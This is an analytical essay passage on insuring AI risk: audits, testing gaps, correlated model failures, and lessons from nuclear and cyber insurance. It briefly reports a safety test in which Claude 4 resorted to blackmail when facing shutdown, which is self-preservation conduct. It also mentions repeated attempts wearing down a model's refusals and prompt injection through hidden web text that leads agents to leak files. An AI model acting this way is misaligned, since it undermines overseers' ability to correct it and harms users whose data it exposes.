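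They also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer or picked safer customers, and either would support Trout's argument. But cautious firms may simply be more likely to buy insurance.

### AI audits and who sells them

An insurer that doesn't want to run its own tests can ask whether an applicant has passed somebody else's. Trout and colleagues compare four published standards and frameworks, using hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as an example:

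| Standard | Publisher | How often it changes | Requires set test scores | What it asks for on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Probably every five years | No | Nothing specific, only general checks that the system works |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards agency | Every few years | No | Recommended safeguards, all voluntary |
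| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group | Not known | No | A general check on outputs |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Every quarter | Yes | Specific safeguards and an outside test |

AIUC-1 comes closest to what an insurer needs for pricing, because a company has to reach set scores in quarterly tests. The kind of audit Trout and colleagues recommend begins with a detailed review of technical safeguards, plans for handling incidents, and legal policies. The company then gets time to fix what the auditors find before a second round. After that, testers repeat the technical tests every few months, and auditors review all the controls each year.

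AIUC-1, the most demanding of these standards, covers businesses that build or use AI agents. It is the wrong standard for frontier developers because it has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. An insurer might learn a good deal from a certificate about a customer-service agent built on Anthropic's Claude, but the certificate wouldn't cover how Anthropic trains Claude or contains it during testing.

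The people making this case also have a commercial interest in it. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, though he says he finished the research for his 2025 paper before he joined, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative rather than AIUC. The comparison of standards discloses that three of its authors, including Trout, work for the company. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article by Trout and AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, calls risk modelling the critical missing piece and presents AIUC as one of the few organisations working on it.

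The argument may still be right, and insurers benefited from a similar venture when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Evidence that companies with better audit results later have fewer claims would settle the matter. Trout and colleagues expect the first years of auditing to show which controls reduce losses and which tests best predict them, so they evidently don't think anyone knows yet.

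### What a test can miss

Some failures show up only in use. A model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth attempt, as Trout and colleagues note, so short tests make it look safer than it is. Many agents can also fail together, for instance when each relies on another's mistaken output. Testers can corrupt one agent in a group and see whether the fault spreads, but they can't test every combination of agents, customers and attackers that a popular product will meet.

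The applicant also controls much of the examination. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the depth of a test depends on the access an applicant grants. They want insurers to reward customers who share summary scores, which brings back the difficulties of voluntary disclosure. A developer that has run five red-teaming exercises can share the two with the best results, and the insurer may never learn of the other three.

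An insurer can avoid that by commissioning its own tests, which is fairly easy for a model already on sale. Testing is much harder for an unreleased model, or for agents the developer uses only internally, because an outsider can't scan them the way a cyber insurer scans a website. These may be among the developer's more dangerous systems.

Monitoring has the same problem. Trout and colleagues hope that model providers and cloud companies will give insurers data on how customers use AI, including which tools an agent calls, how often safety filters block it, and whether a person really approves its important actions. This could work very well for deployers, because their suppliers already hold the data. But a frontier developer is itself the supplier, so an insurer that wants the same data about Anthropic's or OpenAI's own agents will mostly have to ask the developer for it.

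Trout concedes much of this. He warns that information gaps between insurers and their customers, especially AI developers, could remain large.

### Prices that ignore care

As a fallback, Trout argues that insurers don't need to know much about each developer, because they can set premiums by company size, sector and scale of deployment, which are easy to check. In his longer paper, he argues that such crude measures keep cyber insurers' loss ratios under control even though they struggle to price each customer's security.

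Trout cites a respectable record. In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack cost insurers about $60 million and the NotPetya attack about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio for the year was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he blames on the pandemic, and have since come back down. He adds that the industry is profitable partly because of exclusions and low limits on catastrophic losses.

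But a healthy loss ratio is not evidence against adverse selection. In the worked example of market unravelling, the insurer's premiums exactly matched its losses while more than 70% of firms went without cover. By Trout's own standard, a loss ratio below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much, so the 2017 figure is about as consistent with overcharging safer customers as with pricing them accurately.

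Crude prices also give nobody a reason to be careful. Take two developers of the same size in the same business. One has expected losses of $20 million a year. The other spends $3 million on extra oversight, which cuts its expected losses to $12 million. An insurer that can't see the difference charges both $16 million, so the careful developer pays $19 million including oversight and the careless one pays $16 million. If the insurer could see the difference, the careful developer would pay $15 million and the careless one $20 million. At the crude price, a careful developer might drop the oversight or the insurance.

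Trout accepts that insurers lose an important tool when they can't base premiums on how careful a developer is. But he argues that a premium based on deployment still discourages a developer from deploying too much, which matters if competition is pushing companies to release products too quickly. That is a benefit, but it doesn't help insurers tell careful developers from careless ones. In their opinion article, he and AIUC's founders take a stricter position, that insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour unless they can model a technology's risks accurately.

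His better reply is that insurers can refuse to cover anyone who lacks certain protections, as cyber insurers already do. An AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email take control of an agent. Such a requirement brings every customer up to a minimum standard. Insurers need discounts to reward anything beyond it, and some cyber insurers cut premiums by up to 25% for excellent security. But then their prices are no longer crude, and they again need detailed information about each customer.

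### How well did insurers price nuclear accidents?

Trout's most striking evidence comes from nuclear power. He reports that insurers put the frequency of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), while the latest government report at the time put it at 1 in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be far closer. He describes their pricing as remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s, despite very limited data.

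The 1-in-400 figure comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on paying for the dismantling of reactors. They inferred it from what insurers charged. One group of commercial insurers sold $300 million of property cover for between $1 million and $1.75 million a year per reactor. Chernick and colleagues estimated that 30% of the premium went on expenses and that 75% of losses came from accidents big enough to use up the whole $300 million. At the lowest premium, the implied chance of such an accident is:

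$1 million × 0.70 × 0.75 / $300 million = 0.00175, or 1 in 571

At the highest premium it is 1 in 327. After allowing for investment income, refunds and the prices of other nuclear policies, they settled on roughly 1 in 400, with a range of about 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

These premiums were set in 1981, two years after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. By early 1981, American reactors of the standard type had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident, so dividing one by 517 would have given almost the same answer as the insurers' prices. The 75% that Chernick and colleagues used in their calculation also came from a loss record dominated by that accident. The premiums are therefore a poor test of whether insurers can price a disaster before one happens.

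A 1973 estimate, which Chernick and colleagues mention in a footnote, is a better test. It was also derived from premiums, by a somewhat different method, and came to 1 in 1,700. That is too low by a factor of about three compared with the record up to 1981, while 1 in 20,000 is too low by a factor of nearly 40. A weaker form of Trout's point therefore still holds, although a single accident is not much of a record to judge anyone by.

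The two estimates also measure different things. The government's estimate was for a core meltdown, but insurers also pay for other damage, and Chernick and colleagues say that the figures are "not strictly comparable". The government study itself assumed that major damage to the plant was much more likely than a meltdown. Premiums may also include a charge for uncertainty, in which case this method can overstate the accident rate that insurers expected. Insurers that doubled their prices because they didn't know the odds would have appeared, after Three Mile Island, to have judged the risk well.

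Official estimates soon caught up. A notice from the NRC (1982) gave a range of roughly 1.7 to 4.5 serious accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or between about 1 in 590 and 1 in 220. That estimate drew on Three Mile Island and two near misses, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco. To show that insurers had been more accurate than the government, Trout cites the NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), which estimates how likely various events were to have led to core damage. So the evidence that insurers priced nuclear risk well without much loss data comes partly from near misses that a regulator collected.

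Nuclear inspections support Trout's argument better than the 1-in-400 figure does. The insurers' pool visits each reactor it covers and can add a surcharge based on what its engineers find. These ratings correlate with the NRC's own reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. So insurers with enough access learned something about individual plants that the public couldn't see. But a power plant changes slowly and stays in one place, advantages that an AI insurer lacks. The industry also began pooling incident data after Three Mile Island, so nuclear power is an awkward example of insurers doing without shared records.

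Knowing more did not lead the pool to offer much more cover, either. Trout notes that its members now pass on less of their risk to reinsurers, a sign of growing confidence in their pricing. Yet the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially higher than it was in 1957.

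## The case that past AI incidents say little about future losses

An insurer with every developer's incident file might still price AI risk badly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw this lesson from cyber insurance in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Companies have strong incentives to hide their failures, but some of the problems they describe would remain if nobody hid anything. Loss data go out of date quickly, and attackers change tactics when their targets add defences. Most companies also rely on models from a few developers, which exposes insurers to correlated losses.

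The main example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By 2019 insurers had been selling cyber policies for about two decades and had their own claims files. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 still surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Even with complete records up to 2018, they might not have predicted the surge, since the attackers were doing something new.

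In a follow-up paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) accept that insurers could model some AI risks well. Crashes of self-driving cars, for instance, are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to support a forecast. They doubt that insurers could do the same for chatbots that quote wrong prices, agents that send money to the wrong account, or rarer disasters such as an AI system helping someone carry out a biological attack. They still want laws that make companies report AI incidents, and they expect the data to help insurers, but not enough to price most AI risks accurately.

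### One fault, many customers

Insurance works because losses average out. Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies, and the yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how much it typically differs from its average. If the losses are independent, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With 1,000 policies that is 0.032σ, so the insurer can predict its total losses well even if it can't predict any one customer's.

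Now suppose that each pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move together. The formula becomes:

Standard deviation of the average loss = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If 1,000 policies each have a loss with standard deviation σ, and the correlation ρ between any two losses is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.32σ, ten times what it would be if the losses were independent. Selling more policies barely reduces it, because it can't fall below σ√ρ. The 1,000 policies spread risk about as well as ten independent ones would.

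If each of an insurer's 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer expects to pay $10 million. The standard deviation of its total payout is about $3 million if the losses are independent, but about $32 million if the correlation between any two customers' losses is 0.1.

An insurer might not notice a correlation of 0.1 between its customers' losses in its data. Such a correlation could arise if a fault in a shared model hit all 1,000 customers about once in a thousand years, and an ordinary year brought roughly nine unrelated losses. Ten years of complete records would then have a 99% chance of missing the fault. An insurer that relied on them would underestimate its expected losses by only 10%, but it would not know that it could owe $1 billion in a single year.

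Nobody has measured this correlation for insured AI losses. The closest evidence is in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, where Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. Averaging across more models could not reduce the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. More capable models were more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference.

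The result suggests that insurers may not protect themselves by covering some customers of OpenAI and some of Anthropic, although the evidence comes from only seven models and from odd trades in a simulation rather than insurance claims. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings, in which models from different providers picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

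Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which traders that all used the same model gradually replaced random traders. With neutral news commentary, every trade the AI traders made pushed the price towards the asset's true value. The researchers then gave all the AI traders commentary with the false claim that the official valuation was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level with random traders alone. An incident log from the neutral markets would have been empty, so it would not have helped predict how the same AI traders behaved when they all received the same false information.

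Insurers cover some correlated losses, such as hurricane damage, but Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, argue that a failed model is harder to cover. A storm comes from outside and has a measurable strength, while a bad model update can reach every customer at once and has no obvious scale of severity. After comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, they identify dependence on a few models as the one new obstacle to insurance. They found no product that publicly claims to cover the combined losses. They also think that wrong answers from individual chatbots are often independent and insurable, so the objection applies much more to some AI losses than to others.

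The argument about correlated losses also applies more to deployers than to developers. If an insurer covers five developers, the standard deviation of their average loss is 0.45σ when their losses are independent and 0.53σ when the correlation is 0.1, where σ is the standard deviation of one developer's loss. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of customers. However, claims under a single developer's policy can also be correlated if one fault harms thousands of people who then all sue.

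### How quickly a clean record loses its value

Suppose a developer has gone *t* years without a serious accident. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rt). That chance drops to 5% when *rt* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

r = 3 / t

Three years without a serious accident can't rule out a rate of about one a year. A developer would need 300 such years to lower that upper bound to one a century. Pooling developers' records helps a little. If five developers share the same underlying rate and each has gone three years without a serious accident, the bound falls to 0.2 a year.

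These bounds assume that the older years of data still apply to the developer's current model. If only the last six months do, the bound rises from one accident a year to six, and the bound for the five developers together rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Nobody would expect six serious accidents a year from a model just because it is six months old, but the record does very little to exclude that rate, so an insurer has to base its estimate on something else.

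Growing use has a similar effect even when the model stays the same. An agent might handle 1 million tasks in its first year, 3 million in its second and 9 million in its third, all without a serious accident, and then 27 million in its fourth. The three-year record covers 13 million tasks, so the upper bound is 3 accidents per 13 million tasks, or about six in the fourth year. Tripling is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. They also say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would make those tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy.

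Actuaries have a standard way to decide how much a customer's own record should count, called credibility weighting:

Estimate = Z × the customer's own average + (1 − Z) × the insurer's starting estimate, where Z = n / (n + k)

*n* is the number of years of relevant experience, and *k* is the number of years needed before the customer's record gets half the weight. Suppose *k* is 3. The insurer starts from an estimate of $50 million a year for any developer, and a careful developer's own losses have averaged $10 million. With three years of relevant experience, *Z* is one half and the estimate is $30 million. With six months, *Z* is one seventh and the estimate is about $44 million. The careful developer's average losses are the same in both cases, but they lower the estimate by $20 million in the first and by less than $6 million in the second.

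Successive models have a lot in common, so experience from before the current model should still count for something. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and each release halves the value of all earlier experience. The total is then half a year, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on, which never exceeds one year however long the developer keeps records. With *k* at 3, *Z* can't rise above 25%.

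Some accidents, though, result from a company's practices rather than from a particular model. A developer that habitually leaves real passwords on its test machines will probably do the same when it tests its next model. A record of each incident's root cause should therefore stay useful longer than a count of incidents.

The value of *k* also depends on what the insurer counts. It equals the variance of a developer's count from year to year, due to chance, divided by the variance of the true averages across developers. When events happen at random, the variance of a yearly count equals its average. If serious accidents average 0.1 a year per developer, and the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 across developers, then *k* is 0.1/0.05², or 40 years, and six months of experience gets a weight of about 1%. If near misses average 40 a year with a standard deviation of 20 across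 developers, *k* is 40/20², or a tenth of a year, and six months gets a weight of 83%.

Half a year is far too short to learn a developer's accident rate, but long enough to learn whether the developer has more near misses than its rivals. This is a reason not to dismiss incident records entirely.

### Many small losses and one huge one

*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) analysed cyber incidents from three large databases and found that, in most cases, losses had such heavy tails that the fitted distributions had an infinite mean. Although every actual loss is finite, an infinite mean implies that the average of past losses never stabilises, because a single new loss can exceed all earlier ones combined. Hackers stole the details of nearly 94 million credit cards from the retailer TJX in what was the largest known data breach when it became public in 2007. Yahoo's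 2013 breach affected nearly 3 billion accounts, more than 30 times as many.

A simple model shows how little ordinary incidents can reveal about extreme losses. Suppose every incident costs at least $100,000, and the chance that one costs more than *x* is ($100,000/*x*)^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. An insurer has exact costs for 100 incidents and uses them to estimate that α is 1, with a standard error of about 0.1. The true value could plausibly lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If α is 1, 1 incident in 10,000 costs more than $1 billion. At 0.8 it is 1 in 1,600, and at 1.2 it is 1 in 63,000, a 40-fold range even though the insurer's cost data are exact.

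With 10,000 incidents the range would shrink to less than 1.5-fold. More disclosure can therefore help a great deal, but only if one formula describes every loss from $100,000 to $1 billion, which is doubtful for AI. Trout and colleagues describe how the worst incidents went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer with data on a thousand invented refund policies would still know almost nothing about what happens if an agent shuts down a hospital's computers.

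The cyber data also suggest that secrecy is not the main reason the tail is so hard to measure. Eling and colleagues used the introduction of American breach-notification laws to check whether unreported incidents had distorted the loss figures, and found no strong evidence that they had. Their data had other gaps, since the largest database gave a financial loss for only about 5,800 of its 111,000 incidents. The shape of the tail is also in some dispute. Eling and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Woods and colleagues in which a distribution with a thinner tail fitted better.

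The number of malicious incidents grew exponentially over two decades, but Eling and colleagues found no significant rise in overall severity, because so many of the new incidents were small. At the same time, the tail of the loss distribution for malicious incidents grew heavier, which an insurer that watched only typical losses would have missed.

### When a report changes the risk

Suppose a developer discloses that attackers used hidden text on web pages to make its agent leak customers' files ten times last year. If the developer fixes the fault, there may be two leaks next year. If attackers read the report and try the method on agents that still have the fault, there may be 30 across the industry. Premiums based on last year's ten leaks would be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

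Who receives the report therefore affects pricing as well as secrecy. A confidential report to an insurer can lead to a fix without teaching attackers anything. Trout also expects this cat-and-mouse problem to be smaller in AI than in cyber insurance, at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators, because many AI failures are accidents.

Disclosure can also change the cost of an incident. California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002, and people who learned that companies had lost their data began to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 survey in which breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. An insurer that priced breach coverage using costs from before the law would have left out much of the legal expense, the largest of these costs. Mandatory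 reporting of AI incidents could likewise make old cost figures obsolete just as new ones start to arrive.

Reports also arrive late. When Eling and colleagues corrected for the delay between a cyber incident and its appearance in a database, they found that incidents were growing much faster than in the raw figures. This delay is particularly bad for AI insurers because data on the current model comes from the most recent months, which are the least complete.

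### Other risks with poor records

Insurers already cover risks with several of these defects, mostly by limiting how much they will pay. The model with 100 incidents shows why limits help. The table gives the average amount an insurer would pay per incident under a small and a large limit, for the plausible values of α:

| α | Limit of $10 million | Limit of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $860,000 | $2.8 million |
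| 1.0 | $560,000 | $1.0 million |
| 1.2 | $400,000 | $520,000 |

The highest figure is about twice the lowest under the $10 million limit, but more than five times the lowest under the $1 billion limit. The same records that are good enough to price a small policy are therefore a poor basis for pricing a large one. Losses above the limit still fall on the customer, or on whoever the customer harms.

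Terrorism is a less reassuring precedent. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, by Trout's account, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The government had to provide subsidised insurance and reinsurance. Vendors now sell terrorism models, and underwriters told Trout that they are very unsure of these models but prefer them to nothing. So insurers can cover a changing, hostile and correlated risk, but in this case they needed government support.

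Trout concludes more broadly that insurers price dangers reasonably well only when they have thought of them in advance. His best example is Covid-19. Life insurers had been modelling pandemics for years and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses, partly because courts rejected exclusions that the insurers believed they had written. This is a good argument for scenario planning, but life insurers also had historical data on epidemics, so their success is weak evidence that insurers can do without such data.

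Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, points out that cyber insurers relied on scenarios, catastrophe models and reinsurance before they had long claims records, and expects AI insurers to do the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses scenarios to estimate the size of losses from AI agents and checks the estimates against loss records from other fields, but does not use those records to estimate how often agents will fail. This is sensible because the cost of a lawsuit or a day's lost business carries over from other fields much better than the frequency of accidents does.

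AI insurers may have less time to learn than cyber insurers had. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature. AI insurers also lack some of the tools that insurers use for storms. Investors take on part of the hurricane risk through catastrophe bonds, which can pay out when a measured event passes a set threshold. Leung and colleagues say AI has no such bonds because there is no agreed trigger, since a model outage may not correspond to insurers' losses.

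### What an insurer can learn from a near miss

A near miss can show how an accident would happen, even if it can't show how often. Zhu makes a similar point about safety tests, such as one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario where it faced shutdown. He thinks such results show insurers which mechanisms to worry about, though he doesn't count them as loss experience.

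Suppose a developer's file shows that its agents get hold of passwords they shouldn't have five times a year. The insurer guesses that staff fail to notice 1 case in 50, and that 1 in 10 of those leads to a major loss:

5 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.01 major losses a year, or one a century

The file supplies the first number and perhaps some evidence about the second. The third is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. But even without an accurate frequency, the insurer can use what it has learned to require the developer to keep live passwords away from its agents, or to limit what it will pay for this kind of loss.

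Insurers don't seem to follow the public incident record closely. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that matched their list of threats to 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, in which a system's accuracy declines as the world changes, though the study found no such incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may have good reasons to favor drift, since a contract can define a fall in accuracy precisely and cap the payment. Still, the mismatch suggests that a longer list of incidents wouldn't by itself change what insurers sell.

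### Ignorance that both sides share

If past AI incidents are a poor guide to future losses, AI cover could be expensive even without adverse selection. In a simple example, 1,000 firms each face a possible loss of $1 million. The firms and the insurer know that the yearly chance of that loss is the same for every firm, but they don't know whether it is 1% or 9%, and they consider the two equally likely. Each firm's expected loss is therefore $50,000 a year, and each will pay up to 1.2 times that, or $60,000, for cover.

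The insurer expects to pay $50 million a year, but it will actually pay either about $10 million or about $90 million. Because the unknown rate applies to every policy, losses are correlated across policies, as they would be with a shared fault. The insurer therefore needs more capital and charges for it. If the charge raises the premium to $55,000, every firm still buys, but at $65,000 none do and the market closes. Safer firms are no more likely to leave than riskier ones, because no firm knows which kind it is.

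If instead half the firms have a 1% chance of the loss and half have a 9% chance, and each firm knows its own figure, the safer firms stop buying cover and the premium rises from $50,000 to $90,000. Opening the records to insurers would then let the safer firms buy cover for $10,000. When neither the firms nor the insurers know the risk, the records don't show it, and only research, testing or time would help.

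A high premium therefore doesn't show which problem a market has. Trout notes that insurers tend to price new risks high at first because they are uncertain about both the risk and what the policy covers. Based on conversations with insurers, he suggests that a few might sell frontier developers up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Insurers could charge that much because they fear what developers are hiding or because they are unsure about a technology that nobody understands well.

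Insurers can even know more about cyber risk than the firms they cover. In a model by Eling and colleagues, firms learn of new cyber threats later than insurers do, so they underestimate their own risk and buy too little cover. The risk of extreme losses also limits how much cover insurers will sell. Together, low demand and limited supply produce a small market, even if no buyer exploits private knowledge.

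AI developers probably know things about their own risk that insurers don't, but neither side knows how often near misses become serious accidents. Suppose one developer has 20 near misses a year and another has 60, both review their agents equally closely, and somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 near misses becomes a serious accident. The first developer would then average between 0.002 and 0.2 serious accidents a year, and the second between 0.006 and 0.6. If the conversion rate is the same for both, the second is three times as risky, but an insurer that can't see their incident records will charge them the same. Disclosure would let the insurer charge the second developer three times as much, but would leave it almost as unsure as before about what either should pay.

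## Did hidden information make cyber insurance expensive and scarce?

Cyber insurers have for more than 25 years sold cover to customers who are reluctant to discuss their incidents. If hidden records make insurance expensive and scarce, the effect should be visible in this market.

By some measures, cyber insurance has been both expensive and scarce. Eling, Kartasheva and Ning studied American insurers' mandatory regulatory filings for 2015 to 2022 in *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (2024). Cyber premiums grew by about 32% a year but were still only 0.8% of American property and casualty premiums in 2022. The median seller of stand-alone cyber policies, which cover nothing else, collected $2.29 for every dollar of losses and legal defence costs, compared with $1.09 for other liability insurance.

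That comparison probably overstates the price. Insurers charge every year for rare catastrophes, so their coverage looks expensive until one happens, and eight years may be too short a period to include one.

*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) cites a survey of 638 cyber-risk specialists at American firms, in which 62% called premiums fair and 29% called them too high. The four large insurers interviewed for the paper offered maximum cover ranging from about $11 million to $55 million. A $50 million limit would have fully covered 92% of the 994 cyber losses in the paper's database.

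### The ransomware shock

The best-known period of expensive cover began when ransomware attacks surged around 2020. The table shows what happened to stand-alone policies, using figures that Eling and colleagues compiled. The average premium is total premiums divided by the rounded number of policies.

| Year | Premiums | Insurers | Policies | Average premium | Claims per 100 policies | Mean loss ratio |
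|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.49 billion | 113 | 70,000 | $7,000 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 2017 | $0.99 billion | 131 | 100,000 | $9,900 | 4.0 | 43% |
| 2019 | $1.26 billion | 137 | 160,000 | $7,900 | 6.2 | 27% |
| 2020 | $1.64 billion | 145 | 200,000 | $8,200 | 6.3 | 44% |
| 2021 | $3.13 billion | 145 | 260,000 | $12,000 | 5.2 | 55% |
| 2022 | $5.09 billion | 148 | 340,000 | $15,000 | 4.6 | 42% |

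The average cyber insurance premium nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022, while the number of policies more than doubled. Claims per policy fell by a quarter, and more insurers entered the market. If the market had been unravelling, rising premiums would have driven out safer buyers, and those who stayed would have claimed more often.

The cost of each claim rose. A loss ratio of 27% on a $7,900 premium implies losses of about $2,100 per policy in 2019. The same calculation gives about $6,700 for 2021, even though claims had become less frequent, so the average claim must have more than tripled in cost. This estimate is rough because the mean loss ratio weights small and large insurers equally. Still, the increase seems to fit attackers doing more damage to each victim much better than it fits an influx of customers who were more likely to have incidents.

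These numbers could fail to show some adverse selection. Riskier buyers might have larger claims rather than more of them. Insurers were also becoming stricter about whom they covered, which could have lowered the claim rate even if applicants were getting riskier.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators, counts all cyber policies each year. According to its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), the count fell by 6.8% in 2021 while domestic insurers' premiums rose by 75%. Stand-alone policies grew that year, so the whole drop came from package policies, which add a little cyber cover to a general business policy. Package policies fell from 3.79 million to 3.51 million, but their mean loss ratio was only 13%, which is too low to suggest that bad risks had caused the market to unravel. An insurer that stops attaching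 cyber cover to its small-business policies can remove thousands from the count at once. By 2023 the total had passed its earlier peak.

The best evidence of scarcity is that insurers cut their limits. Eling and colleagues cite a broker's report that insurers offering $5 million of cover in 2020 had reduced it to between $1 million and $3 million, even for renewing customers. Prices rose as cover shrank. But an insurer that had just learned that attacks cost far more than it expected would also raise prices and cut limits, even if its customers had told it everything.

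### Prices and capacity since 2022

The tight market did not last. The NAIC report cites the broker Howden's estimate that global cyber insurance rates had fallen 22% from their peak in mid-2022. Total US premiums, including those of foreign insurers, levelled off at $9.84 billion in 2023 and fell by 7% in 2024, their first recorded decline.

Premiums recovered slightly to $9.46 billion in 2025, policies rose by 33% to 5.84 million, and the loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%, according to regulators' figures in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). In early 2026, American rates fell for the eighth quarter in a row. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that most policies are add-ons to other insurance, so the growth in policies is a poor measure of how much cover firms have. In 2024,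 these add-ons made up 55% of policies but only 4% of domestic premiums.

Part of the growth in domestic premiums also came from an accounting change. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, considered premiums roughly flat after adjusting for the insurer Beazley's transfer of business from an offshore company to an American one. Insurance capacity is no longer scarce. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) puts global premiums above $16 billion in 2025 and describes "abundant capacity".

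Cyber insurance prices fell by more than a fifth without insurers getting anything close to a full record of incidents. In a market like Akerlof's, there would be no reason for prices to come back down while buyers' information stayed hidden. The ordinary insurance cycle is a simpler explanation. Large losses push up prices, high prices attract capital, and competition then pushes prices down, sometimes too far. AM Best's Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge raised prices immediately, whereas the latest rise in the loss ratio has come while prices are still falling.

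Better information may also have helped. Anjali Nagrani of CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, told CIO Dive that insurers now generally understand the risk better and pay more attention to security controls. If so, hidden information may have contributed to high prices in 2021, and insurers may then have reduced the problem by inspecting customers' defences. That would fit the view that incident histories are only one way for insurers to get the information they need.

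The closest thing to evidence that safer buyers are leaving the market comes from large companies. In *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*, Fred Eslami of AM Best says that for several years large firms with sophisticated cyber defences have moved some or all of their cover to captives, which are insurance companies they own. The regulators' data don't include this cover. These firms may have moved because they felt overcharged, but large firms can also afford to carry their own losses and may prefer a captive even when insurers offer a fair price.

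If the safest large firms were leaving, claims from the rest should get worse. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb's average claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025, to about $4.4 million. But Chubb blames business interruption and the rising cost of lawsuits, and the average doesn't show how often these firms make claims. Without the captives' loss records, it is hard to tell whether the companies that left were safer.

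### A tax change that made cyber cover scarcer

Eling and colleagues studied what limits the supply of cyber insurance. Insurers can buy reinsurance from an outside company or from an affiliate, which is another company in the same group. In 2022 the median insurer that sold cyber cover passed about half of all its premiums to American affiliates, while the median insurer that didn't sell it passed none to them. Weighting insurers by size shrinks the difference to 53% against 47%.

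A 2017 change in American tax law provided a natural experiment. Some insurance groups had been reinsuring themselves through affiliates abroad, mostly in Bermuda. The law introduced a minimum tax that made this more expensive for groups with average yearly receipts of at least $500 million. The tax was unrelated to hacking or to what policyholders told their insurers, so a drop in cyber cover afterwards would point to the cost of capital as the cause.

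Eling and colleagues compared large insurers that relied heavily on foreign affiliates for their cyber business with large insurers that relied on them less. Growth in cyber premiums was lower in the first group by 14 percentage points in 2018, 30 in 2019 and 22 in 2020. That group's other lines of business showed no significant effect.

Only the 2019 effect is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 2018 result could easily be chance, and the 2020 result is significant only at the 10% level. Eling and colleagues found no strong effect on total cyber premiums, as opposed to their growth. They attribute this to the rapid expansion of the market, and of the exposed insurers in particular. The experiment gives decent evidence that costlier capital slowed the supply of cyber cover for a while, but weaker evidence about how much cover the market lost.

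### Hidden information between insurers and reinsurers

Eling and colleagues' explanation for why insurers depend so much on their own groups involves hidden information, but the insurer is the one that has it.

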